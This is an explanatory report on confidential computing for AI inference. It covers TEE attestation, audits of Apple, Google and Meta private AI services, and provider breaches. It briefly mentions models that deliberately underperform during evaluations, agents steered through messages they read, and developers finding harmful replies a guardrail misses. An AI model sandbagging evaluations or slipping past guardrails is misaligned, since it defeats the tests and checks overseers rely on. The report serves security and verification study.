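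Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built an agent of this kind by running the open-source agent OpenClaw in an Amazon enclave with a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs and replies. Users could verify that a reply had passed through the published guardrail, while the developer's instructions to the agent stayed secret. The check caught every simulated fraud, including 10 changes to the guardrail's code and 100 edited replies. The guardrail and the agent took 25–38% longer than on an ordinary server, and renting the machine cost 18.5 times as much, at $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104.

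The agent called GPT-5.1 over the internet, so the attestation did not identify the weights behind any reply. It also did not make the agent safe. In tests by Jin and colleagues, one of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content. A dishonest developer can also study the published guardrail to find harmful replies that it lets through. The researchers warn against advertising such an attestation as proof of safety.

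Some companies also call an agent with its own wallet autonomous. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) objects that a wallet lets the agent pay without human approval but does not make it independent, because the operator can still shut down its server. Running the agent in a TEE does not prevent the shutdown. People can also steer the agent through the messages it reads, and anyone who is allowed to approve a new version of its software may gain control of the key.

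### Secret tests of secret models

When an AI model is audited, the developer does not want to share the weights, and the auditor does not want to share the test questions because the developer could train the model to pass them. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) put the weights and the questions in one TEE.

The TEE runs a public software image. The developer and the auditor each check its attestation report, then the developer sends it the encrypted weights and the auditor sends it the encrypted tests. The tests run in a sandbox, so code from either side cannot interfere with the hashing and signing. The TEE releases only an overall score and a signed record of the hashes of the model, test code and test data. This record goes into a public transparency log. When a member of the public later uses the model, another TEE checks the model's weights against the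 log, and the receipt for each answer includes the audit score.

Developers often compress a model before deployment by storing its weights less precisely, which changes the hash. The design therefore includes an optional first step in which a TEE compresses the model and signs a statement linking the old hash to the new one. Users still have to accept a test of the compressed model as adequate evidence about the original.

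The prototype ran a compressed Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which cannot use a GPU. The GPU in the comparison ran the uncompressed model.

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| CPU, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no TEE | $0.12 | 202 |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost of their prototype at 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. But the second figure compares the GPU with a CPU running without an enclave. By their own prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of that difference comes from not using a GPU, so the much smaller losses measured on confidential H100s are a better guide to what an audit would cost now. The prototype also requires the auditor to trust the operator, because Amazon both makes the Nitro hardware and runs the cloud.

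*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential computing for safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

### Checking claims about training and deployment

Governments could use the same methods to check whether a developer, or another state, keeps to agreed rules. The simplest proposal is to compare the hash of the weights that passed a safety test with the hash of the weights in use. If they match, the developer has not swapped the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that this was one to four years away, and suggested re-running parts of the training to check that the declared training run produced the final weights.

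Claims about training data are harder to attest, because the data may not fit in protected memory and the software reads it in random order. An ordinary hash changes with the order of the records, so *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiset hash, which is the same in any order. In a simple version, the software hashes each record as it reads it and adds up the results. Three records with the hashes 12, 40 and 25 give 77 in any order, while replacing the last record with one that hashes to 31 gives 83. The prototype, which runs on TDX and an H100, can attest training, fine-tuning, evaluation and chat sessions. It added less than 11% to the time of common operations.

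Such a certificate shows what a chip did, but a state could leave out the certificates for forbidden work. Baker and colleagues therefore want chips that can boot only with software that logs everything. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates TEE attestation for governance as still needing research and development, partly because GPUs could not be combined in confidential mode. GPUs in a single server now can be, but the limitation still applies to training runs across thousands of GPUs.

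### The owner can forge the proof

The main objection is that the party under inspection owns the hardware. A state has laboratories and years of undisturbed physical access, far more than the TEE.fail researchers needed to forge attestation reports. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model, which is reasonable for a cloud customer but not for verifying a treaty.

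Ansari replies that the hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors would probably find, which is the standard for nuclear inspections. This works better the more machines a state must tamper with to cheat. Suppose a state declares 10,000 servers and inspectors open 300 at random. If the state has tampered with 100 of the 10,000, the inspectors will miss them all with a probability of about 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 5%. If it has tampered with only one, they will miss it 97% of the time.

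One stolen key is enough to forge the result of a single safety test, but a false account of a huge training run would probably need forged reports from many machines. One server could not plausibly have done all the work. Inspectors must also reject reports from machines that are not on the declared list, or someone could forge a report with a key from any other genuine chip.

Tests are better run on machines other than the owner's. Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" that both sides guard, where the inspectors secure the chips and the developer controls what information leaves the building. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that if specially secured chips are scarce, states could use them only to test finished models. Baker and colleagues would also monitor ordinary data centres with separate devices that record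 network traffic or power use, and would protect whistleblowers. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical measures until much more research is done, so attestation seems best used as one source of evidence among several.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and recomputation

Two other methods can tie an answer to a model without using a TEE. With zero-knowledge proofs, the start-up first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then supplies each answer with a mathematical proof that the answer follows from the prompt and those weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model, and a stolen hardware key doesn't help an attacker forge one.

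Producing the proof takes a lot of computation because it has to cover every step of the model's arithmetic. In April 2026, Bicakci judged this still prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights. Schnabl and colleagues describe an earlier system as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach. Neither measured a current proof system, so these judgements give only a rough idea of the computation required. The start-up also sees the prompt, which it needs to run the model. Hiding the prompt cryptographically is a separate task and is also slow. Duddu and He cite about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-weight model that computes on data protected in this way.

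Recomputation takes much less computation. The start-up signs a receipt for every answer, and an auditor later picks some at random and reruns their prompts through the weights the start-up claims to have used. If the start-up used a smaller model for 5% of its answers and the auditor checks 100, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4%. The start-up has to commit to its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will check. The auditor would probably miss a substitution in one important case, because it never checks most answers.

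The auditor must also be able to reproduce the answer. Models usually choose each token partly at random, and different hardware can round numbers differently. *EigenAI* (2026) fixes the software, GPU type, driver and random seed so that a second run gives exactly the same bytes. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that without such control, a third party cannot reproduce the output, and a receipt shows only that a particular output was tied to a particular machine state. An auditor could accept approximate matches, but then a model version that is slightly cheaper to run might also pass.

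| Method | Extra cost | Whom the user trusts | Who sees the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt from a TEE | Throughput loss of confidential mode, and milliseconds per answer | Chip maker, and whoever can physically reach the server | Nobody outside the TEE, if it holds |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Prohibitive for large models, according to Bicakci | Designers of the proof system and its software | Operator |
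| Recomputed sample | Inference for the sampled answers, and any loss from fixed settings | Auditor | Operator and auditor |

The hospital also wants to keep its records from the start-up, and only the TEE is a practical way to get both privacy and proof of which model answered. An auditor who is allowed to see the prompts and mainly wants to catch routine model substitution could recompute a sample of the answers without a TEE.

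All three methods identify the weights without testing how the model behaves. Bicakci observes that a badly trained model that an agency applies consistently will produce bad assessments with valid attestations. Attestable Audits also attaches a test score to the hash, but the score covers only the questions in the test. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that some models deliberately underperform during evaluations. The same weights can also behave differently under another system prompt, so an audit score may not apply to the service the hospital uses.

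## Private AI services in use and what audits found

Apple, Google and Meta already run language models inside TEEs for consumers. Users don't read the attestation reports themselves; software on their phones checks the reports to determine whether a server can be trusted. The company that runs the service usually wrote that software.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, uses servers with Apple chips to handle requests too demanding for a phone. Each server sends the phone an attestation report, and the phone compares the report's measurements with a public log, according to Converge Digest. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would also use Google's data centres. The servers there combine Intel TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's older servers remain in use alongside them, InfoQ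 (2026) reports.

An ordinary confidential VM is designed to protect against a hostile host and does not attest it. Apple instead includes the host's software in the trusted computing base and promises to open it to inspection. According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026), Google and Apple built an open-source host stack for this purpose. This is a sensible defense against side channels, because an attack like TDXRay needs a malicious hypervisor, and a phone that accepts only published host software should refuse a server that runs one.

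Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key alone should not let an attacker pass off a fake server as genuine. To limit the damage from a software flaw, a separate process handles each request's incoming network data, the inference software restarts often, and a separate confidential VM holds the attested keys.

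Apple planned to phase in these protections during a summer 2026 preview and update its security guide later that year. It has promised to publish every binary and give researchers access to live servers. Until outsiders report on the binaries and servers, the evidence for the Google-hosted part is mainly Apple's description.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google runs the Gemini models for some phone features on its own accelerators, sixth-generation and later TPUs. Google describes the TPU platform as comparable to a typical TEE, with no administrative access to running workloads. Servers with AMD SEV-SNP receive the requests, choose a TPU and filter the answers.

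In the system described in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), an audit by the security company NCC Group, the phone encrypts its request with a public key that it already knows. A Google service called Keystore holds the matching secret key and uses it only for a server with a valid authorisation token. Another Google service, Borg Prime, issues that token after checking the server's attestation report, so the phone does not rely directly on the chip maker's signature.

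Google also uses blind signatures to limit how often each phone uses the service without learning which phone sent which request. The phone chooses a token *m* and a random number *r*, then sends *m* · *r*<sup>*e*</sup> mod *n*, where *e* and *n* form Google's public key. Google checks that the phone is genuine and within its limit, then raises the number it received to its secret exponent *d*. The phone divides the result by *r*, which leaves *m*<sup>*d*</sup>, a valid signature on a token that Google has not seen.

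Suppose *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7. A phone with *m* = 5 and *r* = 2 sends 7, because 5 · 2<sup>3</sup> = 40 leaves 7 after division by 33. Google returns 28, and the phone divides by 2 to get the signature, 14. Anyone can check it, because 14<sup>3</sup> leaves *m*, or 5, after division by 33. The phone later presents 5 and 14. Without knowing *r*, Google cannot match them to the 7 it signed.

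The phone then connects through a relay, run by Cloudflare or Fastly, that hides the phone's internet address from Google's servers. The servers can read the request, but the relay cannot.

### Meta's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them, which ordinarily also prevents Meta's servers from summarising them. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) introduced a TEE service for users who want such features. In May 2026 Meta extended it to Incognito Chat, a mode for conversations with its assistant (The Next Web, *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*). Meta promised in its announcement that "no one - not even Meta - can read your conversations" (quoted in PPC Land, *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*).

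The service uses AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia H100 GPUs. The phone connects to a confidential VM called the orchestrator and checks its attestation report. The orchestrator then checks the confidential VMs that run the language model and those that screen its answers. The phone also requires a signature from Cloudflare showing that the orchestrator's measurement is in a public log. Fastly relays the requests and hides the phone's address. Anonymous credentials, which work much like Google's blind tokens, limit how many requests each user can send.

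Keeping requests anonymous also limits targeted attacks. An insider who has compromised one server cannot send a chosen person's messages to it without knowing which requests come from that person. In Meta's service, this protection depends on Fastly and Meta keeping their records separate, as their contract requires.

### The services compared

Microsoft and Google also rent confidential machines with GPUs that customers can use to build private AI services. Microsoft offers Azure Attestation to check such machines. Chrapek's team ran its speed tests on Microsoft's H100 machines. Google Cloud offers machines with the RTX PRO 6000 in preview. According to InfoQ, the certificate company DigiCert provides independent attestation for Google's customers.

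| Service | Hardware | What the operator attests | What outsiders can inspect | How requests stay unlinked | Whom the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple chips, or Intel TDX with Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan | Server software, including the host's on Google Cloud | Public log and binaries, with research access to servers | A stated requirement, with no method in the 2026 announcement | Apple, the chip makers and, on Google Cloud, Google's physical security |
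| Google's Private AI Compute | AMD SEV-SNP and Google TPUs | Server software, to Google's own Borg Prime | Hashes in a public ledger, with more access planned | Outside relays and blind tokens | Google as a whole |
| Meta's Private Processing | AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia H100 | Confidential VMs and GPUs | Cloudflare's log and published VM images, but model weights only under a confidentiality agreement | Fastly's relay and anonymous credentials | AMD, Nvidia, Cloudflare, Fastly, and Meta's physical security |
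| Machines rented from Microsoft or Google | A CPU TEE with an Nvidia GPU | The VM and GPU | Whatever the customer publishes | Left to the customer | Chip makers, the cloud company's physical security and the customer's software |

Google's arrangement requires the most trust in a single company. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open design for such services, describes the system's assurances as difficult to verify.

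### The audit of WhatsApp's system

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing before its launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the February 2025 review, which took 12 engineer-weeks. The reviewers had the source code and access to the deployed machines. They assumed that Meta's own engineers might attack the system with lasting physical access, which is a stronger threat than AMD claims to stop.

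The team reported 28 findings, and later checked Meta's repairs.

| Outcome | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully repaired | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Partly repaired | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Left open | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

In April 2026, Trail of Bits published the lessons from its audit in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*. Meta had only partly resolved two of the high-severity findings, so the post overstates the fixes when it opens by stating that Meta has patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. Meta did resolve the four others that the post highlights.

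**Configuration loaded after measurement.** At start-up, each confidential VM read configuration files and certificates from a disk image that the host supplied and the measurement did not cover. One file set environment variables, named settings that Linux passes to a program, and some of these can make a program load additional code. An engineer with access to the host could therefore run a malicious program inside the VM with full rights. The attestation report would still match, so the phone would send its messages. Meta now allows only a fixed set of variables and restricts the length and characters of their values.

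**Hardware tables from the host.** The VM also accepted unmeasured ACPI tables from the host, the weakness that BadAML exploits. Hess and colleagues confirmed the problem by using a table to write a chosen value into the guest's memory. Meta replaced the bootloader with one that checks the table against an expected hash, which the launch measurement now covers. Contrast's developers rejected this approach, but it is probably easier for Meta because it chooses the configuration of its own servers.

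WhatsApp checked that AMD's firmware was recent, but it read the version from the attestation report, which the firmware itself fills in. An attacker who had taken over old firmware could therefore enter the latest version number. The certificate for AMD's versioned key also contains the firmware version, so comparing the two numbers would reveal a false one. WhatsApp originally did not make this comparison, but now does.

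**Reused attestation reports.** WhatsApp's server attached the same attestation report to any number of connections, because the report contained no random number from the phone. Hess and colleagues describe how insiders could have exploited this. The insiders would buy an ordinary AMD server, start Meta's genuine software on it and extract its secret key through a physical attack. They would then take the key and report into Meta's network and put a machine with no TEE between the phones and the real service. After one successful attack in their own laboratory, they could read messages for as long as the phones accepted the report.

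Meta's attestation report now includes the random number that the phone sends at the start of each TLS connection. This stops replay but does not fully bind the report to the connection, and *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, 2026) lists Meta's service among those vulnerable to the later relay attack. Trail of Bits now recommends that the report include a value derived from the whole handshake.

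### What Meta left open

The first of the two partly resolved high-severity findings was that WhatsApp on a user's phone accepted any machine with a genuine AMD chip. Attackers have extracted signing keys from AMD processors and put them online, and AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips at the time of the audit. Someone inside Meta's network could therefore have used one of these keys to impersonate the service. Meta now publishes a hash of each approved processor's certificate in Cloudflare's log. Outsiders can check the log for keys known to be stolen, but they cannot confirm that a listed processor is in a Meta data centre or that nobody has tampered with it.

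The other concerns the link between source code and measurement. Meta's VM images were not reproducible, and developers built the boot firmware by hand. Hess and colleagues give the example of an engineer who changes the firmware to compare only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. Finding a malicious file that matches those 4 bytes takes about 2<sup>32</sup> (4.3 billion) attempts, which is easy for a computer. The altered firmware would behave normally in tests, and its measurement would enter the public log like any other. Meta has since automated its builds and recorded where each component comes from, but outsiders still cannot rebuild a complete image and compare it.

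Some of the lower-rated findings look more important now. The auditors warned that the tokenizer might leak prompts through the processor's caches, but classed this as informational, and Meta left it unresolved. A year later, Hornetz and colleagues recovered prompts this way, though on Intel's TDX rather than the AMD processors Meta uses. Meta also left the length of answers visible to anyone who can see the encrypted traffic. AMD's ciphertext hiding stops the host from comparing encrypted memory over time, but WhatsApp could not require it because its kernel did not support the setting.

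### Errors in using attestation

In the high-severity findings, the hardware measured and signed what AMD designed it to, but Meta's software either accepted something the signature did not cover or failed to check something it did cover. In another of the eight, the machines that ran the language model did not check their GPUs' attestation reports at all. Trail of Bits concludes that these were gaps in implementation and deployment, and expects other companies to make the same mistakes. Meta would have found many of them by testing how its software handled malicious input from the host.

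These findings don't show that the chips are secure. Hess and colleagues excluded AMD's and Nvidia's firmware from their review and attempted no physical attacks, so they were very unlikely to find a flaw like Fabricked. They did find evidence that a service can fail even when its processors work, so little can be inferred about a service's security from a list of its hardware.

NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a second audit commissioned by Meta, which covered the feature that summarises messages. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 21 findings in this audit, which brings the total for the two audits to 49. Both audits may have counted some of the same findings. The counts also reflect how hard the auditors looked, so the absence of findings for a service with no published audit doesn't show that it is more secure.

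### The audit of Google's system

NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute between April and September 2025 and writing the public summary that followed. Its report, by Anderson and colleagues, describes much milder problems than Trail of Bits had found at Meta. An attacker might identify a user by matching the time a phone requests a token with the time it sends a query, but only under particular conditions. Google replied that traffic from many simultaneous users makes this matching difficult. Two other problems could let an attacker exhaust a server's or user's resources. There was also a weakness in the connection protocol, with no known exploit.

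Part of the difference comes from the review's scope, which excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform and the phone apps. Most of the serious findings at Meta concerned the corresponding parts of its system. NCC Group also had to rely on Google for some of its evidence. To show that a crashing server did not save users' data, Google shared a screen and crashed three programs while the auditors watched. The auditors noticed that developers could still read error messages from a crash. Google said that its software removes user data from these messages, but acknowledged that it could not rule out bugs in the removal.

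Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design protects users well against a rogue administrator, but not against Google "as a whole organization". Google could have Borg Prime authorise a modified server that copies every request. The researchers call this power unavoidable, because Google designs the TPUs and could build a leak into them.

The argument is sound for the TPUs but does not justify the role of Borg Prime. If phones checked AMD's signature themselves and compared the measurement with a public log, Google could run malicious software only by forging a report, publishing the software or altering its chips. Issuing a false token is easier and leaves less evidence for outsiders to find. Google said in 2025 that future releases would let experts inspect attestation evidence from both the phone and the server.

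### Promises of zero data retention

Most businesses that worry about the privacy of their prompts rely on a contract instead of a TEE. Under zero data retention, a provider promises not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. The provider can still read them during processing, and the customer usually cannot check whether it keeps the promise. The Cross-Border Data Forum draws the same distinction when it calls Incognito Chat's protection architectural rather than contractual.

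In November 2026 the security company Dragos published a rare test of such promises. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes sending AI services two million prompts containing canary tokens, bait that raises an alarm when someone uses it. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that each prompt contained a unique web address and fake Amazon login keys for an empty account. If anyone tried a key, the researchers knew which prompt that person had read. They found breaches at three providers, theft of prompts, and providers that had ignored settings for zero data retention.

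The method can prove that prompts leaked, but it can't prove that none did. Suppose a thief tries one in every hundred keys they find. If 500 of a provider's test prompts leak, the chance that at least one alarm goes off is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or 99%. If only 20 leak, it is 18%. The method would not detect an employee who reads prompts out of curiosity and never tries the keys.

OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many inference providers, acted on the findings. According to its report *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (individual models that a provider offers), in some cases as a precaution. OpenRouter itself had suffered no breach, but it had been passing on assurances it could not check. It plans to run similar tests continuously and to look for providers that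 forward requests to third parties.

### Breaches at confidential providers

A TEE would prevent some of these leaks, such as an administrator copying prompts from memory or a provider secretly adding logging to software that the customer has approved. But companies that sell confidential inference also had problems in November. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) writes that the three providers OpenRouter removed were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Phala sells only TEE-based inference. OpenRouter has not named the three, though it links to a preliminary incident report from Phala. Removal alone does not show that Phala's TEEs failed.

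NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who exploited a flaw in the inference server SGLang to run code on one of the company's machines. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the machine processed them, including requests in confidential mode. From that machine the intruder reached other systems and downloaded the account details of about 100 users, along with the chat histories of agents that ran outside any TEE.

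The attacker did not need to defeat the processor or the GPU, because the inference server has to process prompts in plaintext and anyone who takes control of it from inside can read them. The takeover would not have changed the launch measurement. Apple restarts its inference software often and keeps keys in another VM to counter this kind of attack. These measures shorten an intrusion but cannot hide the prompts that the compromised program handles during it.

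### How far leading models are available

| Developer or provider | What it offers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini models for phone features | In use |
| Apple | Its own models, some built with Gemini technology | In use, with the Google-hosted part announced as a preview |
| Meta | Its assistant and writing tools in WhatsApp | In use |
| Cohere | Its own models for businesses | Announced in September |
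| Phala, NEAR AI and similar providers | Mostly models whose weights are public | In use |
| OpenAI | Private inference | In testing |
| Anthropic | Confidential inference | Published research |

Cohere, a Canadian developer, is unusual in offering its own models to businesses in this form. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that each customer gets a separate installation that neither Cohere nor the cloud company can inspect. Cohere plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can confirm it keeps no logs. Until then, outsiders can use an attestation report to identify the software but cannot judge what it does.

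Cohere is also a partner in DataEnclave, a product that lets companies run a developer's model in their own data centres. Gillin (2026), in *Vast Data launches confidential computing service for sensitive workloads*, explains that the developer and the customer each control their own encryption keys. The customer's data can stay in its own data centre, but the developer's weights sit on hardware the customer owns. After TEE.fail, that is a serious risk for the developer, who must trust the customer not to attach an interposer.

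*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, sets out a design for confidential inference. Anthropic says it is researching and building the technology, which it wants to use to protect its model weights as well as its users' data. OpenAI has also published a white paper, and according to Miller it announced in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives a roughly 70% chance that both companies will launch such a service by mid-2027. This is one person's forecast, though OpenAI's tests make it more plausible.

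Some listings already appear to offer closed models with attestation. Phala's *Anthropic* (2026), a page in the company's catalogue, offers Claude Opus 4.8 with an Intel TDX attestation but does not show that the GPU servers running Claude are attested. The attestation report may therefore cover only Phala's gateway, which receives the prompt and passes it on. A hospital that assumed from the label that nobody could read its records on the servers running Claude would make much the same mistake as WhatsApp's software, by relying on a valid signature for something it does not cover.

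Use on the open market is still small. Miller estimates that TEE-based providers process at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handles each day, or up to 125 billion. The estimate excludes the phone services, whose users get the protection without choosing a provider or paying extra.
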